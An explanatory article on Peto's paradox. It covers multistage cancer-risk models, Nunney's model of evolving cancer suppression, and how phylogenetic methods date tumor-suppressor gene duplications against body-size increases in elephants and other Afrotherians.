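# The timing of tumor-suppressor expansion and body-size increase in evolving lineages

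## Large bodies, cancer risk and how a family tree dates events

Cancer begins when changes in one cell's DNA free that cell from the body's controls on division. Its descendants then multiply and can invade other tissues. An African elephant has more than a thousand times as many cells as the rock hyrax, a rabbit-sized animal that is one of its closest living relatives, and lives decades longer. Cancer nonetheless kills only a small share of elephants. Elephants and whales must have gained stronger defenses at some point in their evolution from small ancestors.

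It is harder to establish when large animals gained these defenses. The defenses could have evolved before, during or after the increase in body size. Biologists can't examine the tumors of animals that died 50 million years ago, so they work from the genomes of living species, a few ancient genomes, fossil bones and zoo cancer records. How much this evidence can show about the order depends on why larger bodies should raise cancer risk and how a family tree dates events.

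### Why more cells and longer lives should mean more cancer

Each time a human cell divides, it copies about six billion base pairs, the letters of DNA, and makes some mistakes. These mistakes are somatic mutations, changes in body cells that offspring do not inherit. Most do no harm. *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017) explains that a few hit the genes that control division, repair DNA or make a damaged cell destroy itself. A cell that collects enough of those can start a tumor. Every division brings another chance of such a mutation, so the risk of cancer should rise with the number of cells in a body and how long they keep dividing.

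Time should matter far more than cell number, because one cell has to collect several mutations. The classic evidence comes from *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954), which compared cancer deaths in England and Wales across age groups. For cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the death rate rose with roughly the sixth power of age, with fitted exponents from about 5 to 6.5. A chain of seven changes in a cell would produce that curve if each had a small and constant chance per year. The chance that any one change has happened by age *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*, and the chance that six have happened is roughly proportional to *t*⁶. Because the seventh has a constant chance per year, the rate at which cells complete the chain also rises roughly as *t*⁶. The fit held only between the ages of 25 and 74.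 Cancers of the lung, breast and prostate departed from it, which Armitage and Doll attributed to smoking habits and hormone levels that vary over time.

In *Cancer and ageing in mice and men*, Peto, Roe and colleagues (1975) separated the effect of age on tumor rate from the effect of how long the animals were exposed to a carcinogen. They applied benzpyrene to the skin of 950 mice, starting at 10, 25, 40 or 55 weeks of age. The tumor rate rose steeply with the duration of exposure, but for a given duration, the age at which exposure began made no difference to the tumor rate.

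Richard Peto, the epidemiologist who led that study, extended the reasoning to comparisons between species two years later. *The real war on cancer* (Nunney, 2012) quotes his observation that a man has 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives at least 30 times as long, yet the two species do not differ vastly in their chances of carcinoma. Peto found it implausible that human stem cells could be a billion or a trillion times more "cancer proof" than those of mice. Cancer does not rise across species with body size and lifespan as steeply as cell numbers predict, a mismatch now called Peto's paradox.

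Within a species, larger individuals do tend to get more cancer, as expected. Nunney cites an analysis of 11 large studies in which each extra 10 centimeters of height went with a 10% higher overall cancer risk in men and 14% in women, and *Cancer risk across mammals* (2021) notes that larger dogs get more cancer than smaller ones. Between species, the prediction that larger bodies bring more cancer fails by orders of magnitude. *Resolving Peto's paradox* (2020) includes a calculation in which a 1% lifetime risk in a mouse becomes a 100% risk at the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale if no defenses are added. Researchers dispute whether larger species get slightly more cancer than smaller ones, but Simons (2025) argues in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* that a small increase would not remove the paradox, because the paradox is the absence of an enormous one.

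### A rough measure of the expected risk

To compare species, biologists often use a simplified formula for intrinsic cancer risk:

K ≈ Dt⁶

Here D is a species' maximum body size, which stands in for its number of cells, and *t* is its maximum lifespan. Doubling body size doubles K, while doubling lifespan multiplies it by 2⁶, or 64. K has no natural unit, so only the ratio between two species' values is meaningful.

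Lynch (2025) compares the elephant and the hyrax in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. A 4,800 kg elephant weighs about 1,333 times as much as a 3.6 kg hyrax and lives about 3.2 times as long. Multiplying the weight ratio by the sixth power of the lifespan ratio (roughly 1,000) gives the elephant about 1.3 million times the hyrax's intrinsic cancer risk. Lynch's commentary gives about 13.4 million because it swaps the two factors and adds a digit to one of them. Lynch puts actual cancer prevalence at about 4.5% in both species, so by this estimate elephants have offset a more than millionfold difference in risk.

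That figure is uncertain because K depends on the sixth power of lifespan, so a small change in a lifespan estimate changes K a lot. The African elephant's entry in the Encyclopedia of Life gives a maximum lifespan of 65 years, and the MitoAge database lists 14.8 years for the rock hyrax. With these values, the ratio of lifespans is 4.4 instead of 3.2, and K differs by a factor of about 9.6 million. The same elephant entry mentions anecdotal reports of captive animals living past 80, which would raise that factor above 30 million.

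The exponent comes from certain human cancers. Nunney points out that retinoblastoma, a childhood eye tumor, needs only two mutations, while other cancers appear to need six or seven. The formula also assumes that cells are equally likely to become cancerous in every species. *The need for evolutionary theory in cancer research* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this assumption: mouse cells accumulate mutations faster than the cells of larger animals, yet rodents get substantially less cancer than carnivores. K is best interpreted as how much protection a species would need if its cells were otherwise like those of other species.

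Closing the millionfold gap between hyrax and elephant need not take many new genes. In Nunney's model, the probability of cancer includes the mutation rate as a factor once for every mutation required, so a small reduction in the rate can greatly reduce the risk. If a cancer needs six mutations, halving the mutation rate cuts the risk 64-fold, and a tenfold reduction cancels nearly the whole gap. Nunney expected most tissues to rely on one to five tumor suppressor genes. The number of extra genes in a large animal therefore doesn't measure how well protected it is, and a single change that a survey overlooks could matter more than all of them.

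### Tumor suppressor genes and their duplicates

A tumor suppressor gene is one whose normal product prevents cancer. Some, called gatekeepers, directly restrain cell division, and others, called caretakers, keep DNA accurate by repairing it or copying it faithfully. The best known, TP53, encodes a protein that can switch on apoptosis, the self-destruction of a cell with damaged DNA. People have one TP53 gene and inherit a version of it from each parent. Those born with one defective version have Li-Fraumeni syndrome and, according to Tollis and colleagues, a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%.

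Their case shows why extra copies of a tumor-suppressor gene look like an obvious defense. A cell with one pair of working copies loses its protection after two damaging mutations. If a duplicate of the gene does the same job, it takes four mutations to remove that protection.

Duplicate genes arise in two main ways. Chromosomes sometimes misalign when they exchange segments during the formation of eggs and sperm, leaving one of them with two copies of a stretch of DNA. That stretch may include the control regions that determine when and where the gene is active. Alternatively, an enzyme copies RNA transcribed from the gene back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome. This copy, called a retrogene, usually lacks the original's control regions.

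Control regions matter because too much tumor suppression does harm. Tollis and colleagues describe two kinds of engineered mice that resisted cancer. Those that overproduced a form of the TP53 protein aged prematurely, while those with extra copies of the gene under its normal controls did not. A retrogene that lands in the wrong place might do nothing or cause damage.

Every gene duplicate starts out in a single animal. It can spread through a population because it helps its carriers, or by chance (genetic drift). Most duplicates then accumulate mutations and stop working, though it can be hard to tell which ones still function. Vazquez and Lynch (2021), in *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians*, point to elephant TP53 retrogenes that contain premature stop signals, normally a sign of a nonfunctional gene, but still make elephant cells more sensitive to DNA damage.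 A duplicate may also have no function for millions of years until another mutation gives it one, or spread because of one function and later take on another (co-option). The methods below date when a gene was copied, but the copy may have begun to protect against cancer much later or never.

### Three possible orders

If the extra tumor-suppressor genes came before large bodies, natural selection cannot have favored the genes for protecting them. The genes must have spread by drift or because they had some other benefit, and only later helped protect larger animals. The duplications should then fall on branches of the family tree older than the growth, and small relatives that split off after the duplications but before the growth should also have the extra copies. If the copies work, those relatives should get less cancer than other animals of their size and lifespan.

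If defenses instead evolved alongside body size, each small increase in size would cause slightly more cancer, selection would favor a new defense, and that defense would allow further growth. Duplicate tumor-suppressor genes should then accumulate on the branches where bodies enlarged and be scarce on branches where they stayed small. Cancer rates should be nearly the same in small and large species, with no lineage differing greatly from the rest.

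In the remaining case, a lineage becomes large while still poorly defended, loses more of its members to cancer, and gains protection only later. Its duplicated tumor-suppressor genes should appear on branches after the size increase, and two large species that inherited their size from one ancestor might have different defenses. Living species can show this order directly if their ancestors grew recently and fast, since their defenses may not have caught up. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of such a lag in *Paradoxical indeed*.

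A lineage can grow slightly larger before it evolves stronger cancer defenses, though hardly a millionfold larger. *Size, longevity and cancer* (2016) calls Peto's paradox circular, arguing that large, long-lived animals can exist only if they already resist cancer. An elephant with only a hyrax's defenses surely could not survive, but the argument is less clearly right for an animal slightly bigger than its parents. In a model from *Towards cancer-aware life-history modelling* (2015), doubling body size shortened expected lifespan by 6% under one set of assumptions and by 2% under another. Such losses are large enough for selection to act on and small enough for a population to survive, particularly if size brings more food, more mates or safety from predators.

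This also means that the orders are not sharply distinct. If a lineage alternated between a spell of growth and a new defense for 20 million years, size would come first within each cycle, but the two would appear to rise together over the whole period. Nunney adds that suppression probably increases in whole units, such as one additional gene, so at any moment some tissues have more protection than they need and others have less. A lineage that had just gained a gene would have more protection than its size required for a while, so it could grow larger.

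Cancer records can also be ambiguous because lineages sometimes evolve smaller bodies. Compton and colleagues note that small descendants of large ancestors may keep strong defenses for some time. A low cancer rate in a small animal is therefore equally consistent with defenses that evolved before large size and with defenses inherited from large ancestors. Telling these histories apart requires an estimate of the ancestors' size.

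### How a family tree dates events

Researchers start with a tree of the species under study, built from their DNA and anatomy and dated with fossils. They then count the copies of each gene in the species whose genomes they have. Vazquez and Lynch, for instance, searched each genome for matches to known human genes, and kept a match only if a search in the opposite direction led back to the same human gene. A statistical model of how copy numbers change then gives a probability for each possible number in each ancestor. Where an ancestor probably had one copy and its descendant two, researchers place the duplication on the branch between them. Vazquez and Lynch accepted only reconstructions with a probability of at least 0.80.

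A similar calculation, called ancestral reconstruction, estimates the body mass of ancestors. The simplest version assumes that mass drifts up or down at random at a steady pace, so an ancestor's estimated mass is a weighted average of its descendants' masses. This works poorly when a few descendants are gigantic, because they raise the average. Other models allow occasional large jumps. In *Fossils and living taxa agree on patterns of body mass evolution*, Puttick and Thomas (2015) applied both kinds of model to Afrotheria, the mammal group that includes elephants, sea cows, hyraxes, aardvarks, tenrecs, golden moles and elephant shrews. The steady model estimated their common ancestor's mass at 1.45 kg, while the model with jumps, which fitted the data better, estimated it at 0.10 kg.

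Including fossils barely changed that best estimate but made it much more certain. With fossil species in the tree, the plausible range for the ancestor was 0.02 to 0.95 kg. Without them the upper limit rose to 12.5 kg, and on a tree built from molecules alone it reached 761 kg, so the first Afrotherian could have been as small as a mouse or as big as a large cow. The choice of model still matters for more recent ancestors. In Elliot and Mooers (2014), *Inferring ancestral states without assuming neutrality or gradualism*, five methods gave estimates from 950 to 2,929 kg for the common ancestor of living elephants. The early fossil relative *Palaeomastodon* weighed over 2,000 kg, which favors the top of that range, the estimate from the model with jumps.

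Researchers often calculate K for extinct ancestors as well. Because these ancestors' lifespans are unknown, the usual procedure, described in *Parallel evolution of reduced cancer risk and tumor suppressor duplications in Xenarthra* (2022), predicts them from reconstructed body mass, so an ancestor's K depends on mass alone. Vazquez and Lynch also assume that actual cancer rates stay roughly constant across species, and therefore treat each rise in K as an equal fall in susceptibility. A "reduction in cancer risk" on a branch thus restates the increase in body size in different units, and cannot count as separate evidence that defenses evolved there.

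An invented tree shows what the method can and cannot settle. It has four living species:

```
──┬──────────────────────────────── A    0.1 kg    1 copy
  └── branch 1 ──┬───────────────── B    3 kg      1 copy
                 └── branch 2 ──┬── C    500 kg    2 copies
                                └── D    4,000 kg  2 copies
```

The lineage leading to B split off 60 million years ago, and C and D diverged 40 million years ago, so branch 2 lasted 20 million years. C and D both have a second copy of a tumor suppressor gene, and A and B do not. The simplest explanation is that the gene duplicated once, on branch 2. If the reconstructed body mass is, say, 2 kg at the start of branch 2 and 1,000 kg at its end, the large increase in size also happened on that branch.

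A family tree cannot show the order of two events on the same branch, so this one does not show that defense and size evolved together. The duplication could have happened 59 million years ago in a 2 kg animal or 41 million years ago in one weighing nearly a ton, and the four living species would look the same either way. The longer the branch, the more history is left unresolved. If the duplication had fallen on branch 1 and the growth on branch 2, the order would be clear.

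Even a clear reconstruction can be wrong if a lineage has lost a gene copy. Suppose the gene duplicated on branch 1, in a small animal, and the ancestors of B later lost the extra copy. The counts at the tips would still be one, one, two and two. The reconstruction will tend to place the duplication on branch 2, because that explains the counts with one event, whereas the true history takes two. The duplicate then looks more recent than it is, and defenses that evolved before large size seem to have evolved with it. Vazquez and Lynch call such hidden events "ghost" duplications. They give the example of a gene that duplicated in the shared ancestor of elephants and sea cows and that manatees later lost. The analysis would assign that duplication to the elephant lineage alone.

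Extinction limits dating in the same way. A hypothetical species E might have left branch 2 about 50 million years ago, weighed 30 kg and died out without descendants. Two copies of the gene in E's genome would mean that the duplication came before most of the growth, and one copy, barring a loss, would put the duplication in the later half of the branch. Bones from E can improve the estimates of body mass, but DNA does not last for tens of millions of years, so the copy number cannot be recovered. Even the ancient genomes available from mammoths and mastodons have gaps. Vazquez and Lynch found that some genes seemed to have duplicated separately in each living elephant species only because the ancient genomes were missing that stretch of DNA.

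C and D both have large bodies and extra copies, but they inherited both traits from one ancestor, so they count as only one observation of duplication matching growth. Similarly, Lynch points out that four related species with little cancer may reflect one evolutionary change. A pattern in the order of events becomes convincing only when it recurs in lineages that evolved large bodies independently.

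### Dating a duplication within a branch

The copies themselves hold some information about time. At the moment of duplication the two sequences are identical, and from then on each gathers mutations of its own. If each copy changes at a rate *r* per site per year, and the two now differ at a fraction *d* of their sites, the duplication happened about

T = d / 2r

years ago. The 2 is there because both copies have been changing. (Over long periods some sites change twice, and the calculation needs a correction.)

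For branch 2, suppose that the two copies in D differ at 10% of their sites and that each changes at 0.1% of its sites per million years. The copies then diverge by 0.2% per million years, which dates the duplication to 50 million years ago. If the oldest large bones from this lineage are 45 million years old, the second copy seems to have appeared before large bodies did. But if the rate could be a fifth higher or lower, the duplication could have happened anywhere from about 42 to 63 million years ago. That range covers nearly the whole branch and includes the date of the bones.

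Comparing gene copies between species offers a partial check on when a gene duplicated. If it duplicated once, before species C and D split, the second copy in C should resemble the second copy in D more closely than it resembles C's first copy. If the two copies within each species are instead most similar to each other, either the gene duplicated separately in each lineage or one copy has been overwriting the other. This overwriting, called gene conversion, erases differences between the copies and makes an old duplication look recent.

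Variation in the mutation rate can also distort the dates. A working gene changes slowly because selection removes harmful mutations, while a nonfunctional duplicate changes freely, so the two copies may accumulate mutations at different rates. The rate probably also falls on branches where body size increases, because larger mammals tend to have longer generations and accumulate fewer mutations per year. Using a rate from small species will then make the duplication seem more recent than it was and bias the result against the conclusion that tumor defenses expanded before body size.

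The dates at the ends of the branch are also estimates. Puttick and Thomas dated the common ancestor of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes to 99 million years ago when they included fossil species as dated tips of the tree, and to about 62 million years ago when they used fossils only to set limits on the ages of its forks. A duplication dated from sequence differences to 80 million years ago would come after that ancestor if the older date is right, but before it if the younger date is right.

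## What evolutionary models predict about the order

Sequence differences and evolutionary trees often date a gene duplication too loosely to show whether it came before or after a change in body size. Models of natural selection can narrow the possibilities by showing which orders a lineage could have survived and what each would have required. The most developed is the evolutionary multistage model, which Leonard Nunney published in 1999 and later applied to whales, elephants and dogs. In this model, protection against cancer evolves, as body size does.

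### Cancer suppression as an evolving trait

The model builds on the multistage theory that Armitage and Doll used to explain why cancer rises so steeply with age. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, writes the chance that an animal develops a particular cancer as

p = C(ukT)ᴹ

- C is the number of stem cells in the tissue, the long-lived cells whose divisions replace worn-out ones.
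- u is the chance that a cell division produces a given driver mutation, meaning one of the changes that move a cell toward cancer.
- k is the number of times a stem cell divides each year.
- T is the animal's reproductive lifespan in years, from birth until it stops breeding and caring for young.
- M is the number of driver mutations a cell needs before it turns cancerous.

A stem cell divides kT times, so its chance of acquiring a given driver mutation is about ukT, and its chance of acquiring all M is about (ukT)^M. With C stem cells, the probability that at least one acquires all M is p ≈ C(ukT)^M. This approximation holds only while p is small; the exact formula levels off at 100%. The rough measure K ≈ Dt⁶ is the same approximation with body size D in place of C, six driver mutations, and u and k equal in all species.

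In Nunney's model, u and M can both evolve. More accurate DNA repair lowers u, and a new tumor suppressor gene raises M by two, one for each inherited copy. Selection can favor such a change once a cancer reduces the species' fitness, or expected offspring, by enough. *Resolving Peto's paradox* puts this threshold at roughly 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size, the number of breeding animals in an idealized population with the same amount of genetic drift. If the loss of fitness is smaller than that, chance matters more than selection.

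### From a hyrax-like ancestor to an elephant

Nunney's example begins with an ancestor like the rock hyrax, which weighs 2.95 kg and reproduces until about age 11. An African elephant averages 3,940 kg and reproduces until about 65. Mass therefore rises 1,336-fold and reproductive life 5.9-fold. If stem cells increase in proportion to mass and nothing else changes, a cancer that needs four driver mutations becomes more likely by a factor of

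1,336 × 5.9⁴ ≈ 1.6 million

Nunney assumes the ancestor had a 0.1% risk of each cancer, about the human risk for most cancers at age 55. Multiplying that risk by 1.6 million gives about 1,600 tumors of a single type per animal, so no lineage could have made this jump in one step.

A lineage that grows gradually faces a much smaller rise in risk at each step, because the whole increase in mass is spread over a little more than ten doublings. If lifespan is unchanged, one doubling of mass doubles C and raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. If reproductive life also lengthens by about 19% per doubling, the average for this path, the risk reaches 0.4%. In both cases, more than 99% of the animals escape that cancer and the population survives.

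Selection could respond even to this small rise. If the effective population size is 10,000, the threshold is 0.005%. A variant that removes the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk would have a selective advantage of 0.1% if every case of cancer deprived an animal of all its offspring. The real advantage is smaller because, when risk rises with the fourth power of age, half the cases occur in the last 16% of reproductive life. If the average case reduces an animal's offspring by a tenth, the advantage is 0.01%, still twice the threshold. With an effective population size of only 1,000, chance would determine the variant's fate until the extra risk reached 0.5 percentage points. Large animals usually live in smaller populations, so their defenses should lag further behind their size.

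There also seems to have been enough time for defenses to evolve between doublings of body mass. Nunney dates the origin of the elephant lineage to about 60 million years ago, which allows nearly six million years per doubling. A variant that spreads by drift alone takes about 4Nₑ generations on average to reach fixation. With an effective population of 10,000 and 25 years per generation, that is a million years, and selection shortens the time. The wait for a useful mutation to arise is harder to estimate. Bodies surely did not grow at an even pace either, and a lineage that doubled in mass three times within a million years could have grown faster than its defenses evolved.

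### How many new defenses an elephant needs

Nunney calculated what would bring an elephant's risk back to 0.1% for three cancers, if the lineage relied entirely on extra driver mutations or entirely on a lower mutation rate:

| Cancer | Driver mutations needed in the ancestor | Extra driver mutations needed in an elephant | Alternative: reduction in mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 4 | 3.6 | 36-fold |
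| Esophageal | 3 | 2.2 | 65-fold |
| Liver | 2 | 1.1 | 217-fold |

Since each suppressor gene accounts for two driver mutations, an elephant needs the equivalent of one or two extra genes. The required reduction in mutation rate is largest for liver cancer, which needs the fewest mutations and so responds least to a lower rate. If cells divide more slowly in larger animals, the requirements fall to between 0.7 and 1.5 extra mutations, or a 12- to 74-fold lower mutation rate. The requirements would also be somewhat lower if elephants tolerate more cancer than hyraxes do. This is possible because *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler et al., 2025) found that cancer prevalence rises with body size across species.

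Nunney considers extra genes the more plausible route. In the mouse-human comparison in *Resolving Peto's paradox*, controlling all three cancers through the mutation rate alone would require a reduction of more than 2,000-fold, but the measured difference is about threefold. A stronger immune system also seems an unlikely explanation, because transplant patients on immune-suppressing drugs get only 1.7 times as many cancers not linked to infection. Cell experiments are consistent with added genetic controls. Researchers could make mouse connective-tissue cells divide indefinitely by disrupting two molecular pathways, but they had to disrupt six in human cells.

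If elephants needed so few extra suppressor genes, each one must have offset the cancer risk from a large increase in size. With Nunney's values for the colon, a stem cell in the hyrax-like ancestor has about a 0.3% chance of acquiring any given driver mutation during the animal's reproductive life. An extra suppressor gene, which takes two more mutations to disable, would cut the cancer risk nearly 100,000-fold. If mass and lifespan then rose together as the lineage evolved toward an elephant, the animal could grow about a hundredfold, to some 300 kg, before its colorectal cancer risk returned to 0.1%. A second gene would offset the added risk from the remaining growth to elephant size.

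Defenses that evolved along with size would therefore be few and separated by long periods of growth. On an evolutionary tree, each new gene would seem to come before nearly all the growth it made safe, even though a rise in cancer had favored it. Partly effective genes and tissues with different needs would make this pattern less clear.

The calculation also assumes that the new gene works independently, so mutations that disable an existing suppressor leave the new one intact. A second complete copy of TP53 would meet this assumption, but a duplicate that only boosts the original gene's activity would not, because it becomes useless once the original fails.

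### If defenses came first

A defense that evolved before large size must have spread by drift or because of some other benefit. Nunney considers drift the most likely explanation for most of the elephant's extra TP53 copies. A suppressor that also repaired DNA in eggs and sperm, for example, could benefit an animal of any size.

A longer life could also favor stronger defenses in a small animal. For a cancer with four driver mutations, doubling reproductive life raises the risk 16-fold, as much as a 16-fold increase in mass. A hyrax-sized animal that bred until age 22 would need as much protection as a 47 kg animal that bred until 11. The longer life would require all of that protection, leaving none to offset a larger body. But genes are gained whole, and by the colon figures above, one new gene would provide more than a thousand times the protection needed, leaving ample room for body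 size to increase.

Studies of rodents give some reason to doubt that the cancer defenses of long-lived species also protect large ones. Seluanov and colleagues, whose work Nunney reviews, measured the activity of telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes and so allows cells to keep dividing, in 15 rodent species. The enzyme was almost completely inactive in the body tissues of the two largest species, the capybara and the beaver, but active in those of all the small species. Its activity correlated with body mass but not with lifespan. The naked mole-rat, which weighs about 35 grams and can live more than 28 years, has a different defense, an additional mechanism that stops its cells from dividing when they become crowded.

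Capybaras and beavers are only distantly related, so each lineage must have shut down telomerase independently. If the shutdown had evolved long before large bodies did, some of their small relatives should share it, but none of those sampled do. This is evidence against this defense having evolved first, though it doesn't show whether the defense evolved during or after the increase in size. Duplicated genes may have a different history. Vazquez and Lynch concluded that tumor-suppressor duplications preceded the largest Afrotherians, and any duplicates that worked in small ancestors would need one of the explanations above.

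### If growth came first

Leroi, Koufopanou and Burt (2003), in *Cancer selection*, argued that cancers that kill the young favor adaptations that lower the mutation rate or restrain mutant cells. Biologists have often assumed that natural selection does not act on cancer, because most of its victims have finished reproducing. TheLKB selection pressure should be strongest when a lineage evolves a new body plan or a longer life. On this argument, the body changes first, then cancer becomes more common, and then defenses evolve. The argument does not establish how long cancer stays more common.

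Nunney's formula implies a limit on how much larger a lineage could become during that period. If reproductive life lengthens with mass as it does between hyrax and elephant, a tenfold gain in mass without new defenses raises the risk of a four-mutation cancer from 0.1% to about 10%. A thirtyfold gain raises it above 50%. A lineage might endure a 10% risk for a while if large size brought major advantages, but it could hardly endure a risk above 50%. If its lifespan stayed short, the tenfold gain would raise the risk only to 1%, so a large animal that dies young can go longer without new defenses. Crespi and Summers (2005) list limits on the evolution of body form among the effects of selection against cancer. A lineage that reached such a limit would stop getting larger until a new defense evolved.

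Dog breeding shows what happens when size increases too fast for defenses to evolve. Breeds range from the 2.1 kg Chihuahua to the 77 kg mastiff, and most European breeds are less than 200 years old. Nunney (2024), in *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality*, tested the multistage model on records from the United States, Britain and Finland. In the American records, cancer caused 4% of deaths in miniature pinschers and 55% in Bernese mountain dogs. A model with four driver mutations fitted the data well overall, though individual breeds varied widely around the curve. Risk rose with weight among small breeds, leveled off at around 30 to 40 kg and fell in the largest. The largest breeds die young, losing about 0.8 years of life for every extra 10 kg, and because the model raises lifespan to the fourth power, shorter lives greatly reduce the predicted risk. Dogs therefore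 show that growth without new defenses brings more cancer, but a wild lineage, without breeders to choose which animals reproduce or people to feed and protect them, might never grow so fast.

### What extra suppressors cost

If a defense evolved before a lineage needed it, it had to persist until then, which depends partly on how much it harmed the animals that had it. The best evidence comes from the two kinds of cancer-resistant mice that Tollis and colleagues contrast. In 2002, Tyner and colleagues reported on the first kind, which had a shortened version of TP53 that kept the normal protein, p53, constantly active. *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* explains that the shortened protein lacks the part where another protein, Mdm2, attaches to trigger the breakdown of p53. The mice strongly resisted tumors, while more than 45% of ordinary mice in the study developed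 them. But the resistant mice lived 96 weeks on average instead of 118, according to *Cancer Cachexia and Dysregulated Phosphate Metabolism*, and their bones thinned and their muscles and organs shrank.

Also in 2002, García-Cao and colleagues made "super p53" mice by adding a 130,000-base-pair stretch of DNA containing the whole p53 gene and its control regions. These mice resisted tumors better than ordinary mice, and *p53 Selectively Regulates Developmental Apoptosis of Rod Photoreceptors* describes their aging as normal. *The p53 Super-Hub Architecture* (2026) notes that Mdm2 still keeps p53 low in these animals until DNA damage occurs, so the extra gene does little before then.

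However, an extra copy of p53 does not stop every cancer. In *p53 dosage can impede KrasG12D- and KrasQ61R-mediated tumorigenesis* (2024), an extra copy significantly reduced the share of mice that developed tumors with one cancer-causing mutation in the growth gene Kras, but not with another.

Poorly regulated copies can also reduce fertility. *TP53 copy number expansion* (Sulak and colleagues, 2016) describes mice with up to 15 extra copies controlled by a different gene's switch. Males with the most p53 were nearly infertile because most of their developing sperm cells destroyed themselves. Sulak and colleagues suggest that such harmful effects explain why so few mammals have working duplicates of TP53.

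Dogs may show a similar trade-off. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) compared seven ancient breeds, which have had longer to evolve defenses, with modern European breeds. At the same weight, the ancient breeds lived 1.3 years longer and had smaller litters, about 6.9 puppies instead of 7.9 at 50 kg. The study interprets the smaller litters as a consequence of better cancer suppression. But the evidence for better suppression is thin, because cancer records existed for only three of the ancient breeds and litter sizes could differ for many other reasons.

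The super p53 mice suggest that an extra, well-regulated tumor suppressor does little harm, but laboratory experiments can't show that it does none. A 1% loss of offspring would go unnoticed in a colony of a few dozen mice. In a wild population with an effective size of 10,000, that loss would be 200 times the threshold at which selection outweighs drift, and selection would remove the gene unless it brought a matching benefit. Nunney also expects a species that evolves a smaller body to lose its excess protection, either because the protection reduces fitness or because drift spreads mutations that disable it.

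A duplicate gene that doesn't reduce fitness still decays if selection doesn't maintain it. If one copy in a million acquired a disabling mutation each generation, half of all unneeded duplicates would be disabled after about 700,000 generations, or 3.5 million years in an animal with a five-year generation. Some extra tumor-suppressor copies could therefore survive a gap of a few million years between duplication and an increase in body size. If a duplicate still works after a gap of 20 or 30 million years, it probably had another use in the meantime.

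## Genome surveys of elephants and their relatives

Nunney's model suggests that an elephant needs the equivalent of only one or two more tumor suppressor genes than a hyrax. Biologists had already found more duplicates than that in elephants by looking for particular genes, chiefly TP53 and LIF. The LIF duplicate makes elephant cells more sensitive to DNA damage. Such targeted searches can't show whether elephants have unusually many tumor suppressor duplicates or when most of them arose, so Vazquez and Lynch searched whole genomes across Afrotheria. They expected tumor suppressor genes to have duplicated mainly on the branches where body size increased, but found duplications in both large and small lineages.

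### Counting duplicates

Vazquez and Lynch searched 13 Afrotherian genomes for matches to 18,011 human genes. They excluded gene families such as the smell receptors, in which it is hard to tell which gene a match belongs to. Nine of the genomes came from living species, and four came from extinct members of Proboscidea, the order that includes elephants: the woolly mammoth, the Columbian mammoth, the straight-tusked elephant and the American mastodon. They also used the genomes of a sloth and an armadillo, which are outside Afrotheria, to help determine which copy numbers were ancestral.

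Poor genome assemblies make copies hard to count. Sequencing machines read DNA in short stretches, which a computer joins into longer pieces. Where the joining fails, one gene can end up split between two pieces and look like two genes. Vazquez and Lynch corrected for this by calculating each gene's average coverage:

average coverage = total length of all matches / length of the gene matched at least once

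Vazquez and Lynch called a gene duplicated if it had at least two copies and an average coverage of at least 1.5, the cutoff that gave the fewest false duplicates in a test set. Two complete copies have an average coverage of 2, while a gene split into halves has an average of only 1 because its two matches cover different parts of the gene. One complete copy plus half of another averages 1.5, so it also counts as duplicated. They included such fragments deliberately because some incomplete duplicates in elephants still work.

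The statistical model used to estimate ancestral copy numbers assumes that a gene is as likely to gain a copy as to lose one, although duplicates are lost much more readily than they arise. The model will therefore miss some losses and date the duplications too late, which biases the results against finding that extra tumor-suppressor copies evolved before body size increased.

### Picking out the cancer genes

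Most duplicated genes have nothing to do with cancer. To test whether cancer genes were overrepresented, Vazquez and Lynch compared the duplicates from each branch with Reactome, a database that sorts genes into pathways. A pathway is a set of genes that work together on one process, such as a type of DNA repair. A pathway counts as enriched if a list of duplicates contains more of its genes than expected by chance. For example, if a pathway includes 100 of the 18,011 genes, a list of 157 duplicates should contain about 0.9 of them by chance, so five would be a clear excess. Vazquez and Lynch then calculated what share of each branch's enriched pathways related to cancer.

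The resulting percentages are based on pathways rather than genes, and the pathways overlap. Twelve cancer pathways were enriched only on the Proboscidea branch. One is a form of DNA repair called global genome nucleotide excision repair, and two others are steps within it. A few duplicated repair genes could have produced all three enrichments.

The percentages also depend on what counts as a cancer pathway. A public peer review of *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians* noted that the draft's text gave 55.8% for the branch leading to elephants and sea cows and 27.8% for the one leading to elephants, while its table gave about 63% and 39%. The reviewer suspected that the text used a narrower definition of a cancer pathway. The published text uses the higher figures.

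Even a random list of genes will produce some cancer pathways. Vazquez and Lynch ran the same test on 5,000 random lists of between 10 and 5,000 genes. About 15% of the pathways that turned up (213 of 1,381) related to cancer, and the share varied somewhat with the length of the list. The genes duplicated on a branch therefore suggest something about cancer only if more than roughly 15% of their pathways relate to it, as was the case for 14 of the 23 branches tested.

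### Growth and duplication on each branch

The table lists the estimated change in body mass alongside the duplications. Every row except the last represents a stem lineage, the branch that leads to the last common ancestor of a group. The first four rows follow the ancestors of elephants from the oldest branch to the youngest.

| Branch | Living descendants | Change in body mass | Duplicated genes | Cancer-related share of enriched pathways | Share in random lists |
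|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoungulata | Aardvarks, hyraxes, sea cows, elephants | 0.26 to 17 kg (×67) | 9 | 0% (0 of 10) | 15% |
| Paenungulata | Hyraxes, sea cows, elephants | 17 to 25 kg (×1.45) | 28 | 18% (4 of 22) | 13% |
| Tethytheria | Sea cows, elephants | 25 to 297 kg (×11.8) | 83 | 63% (29 of 46) | 19% |
| Proboscidea | Elephants | 297 to 413 kg (×1.39) | 157 | 39% (26 of 67) | 10% |
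| Afrosoricida | Tenrecs, golden moles | No major increase | 79 | 37% (10 of 27) | 15% |
| Rock hyrax | Rock hyrax | ×1.6 | 383 | 2.9% (1 of 35) | 15% |

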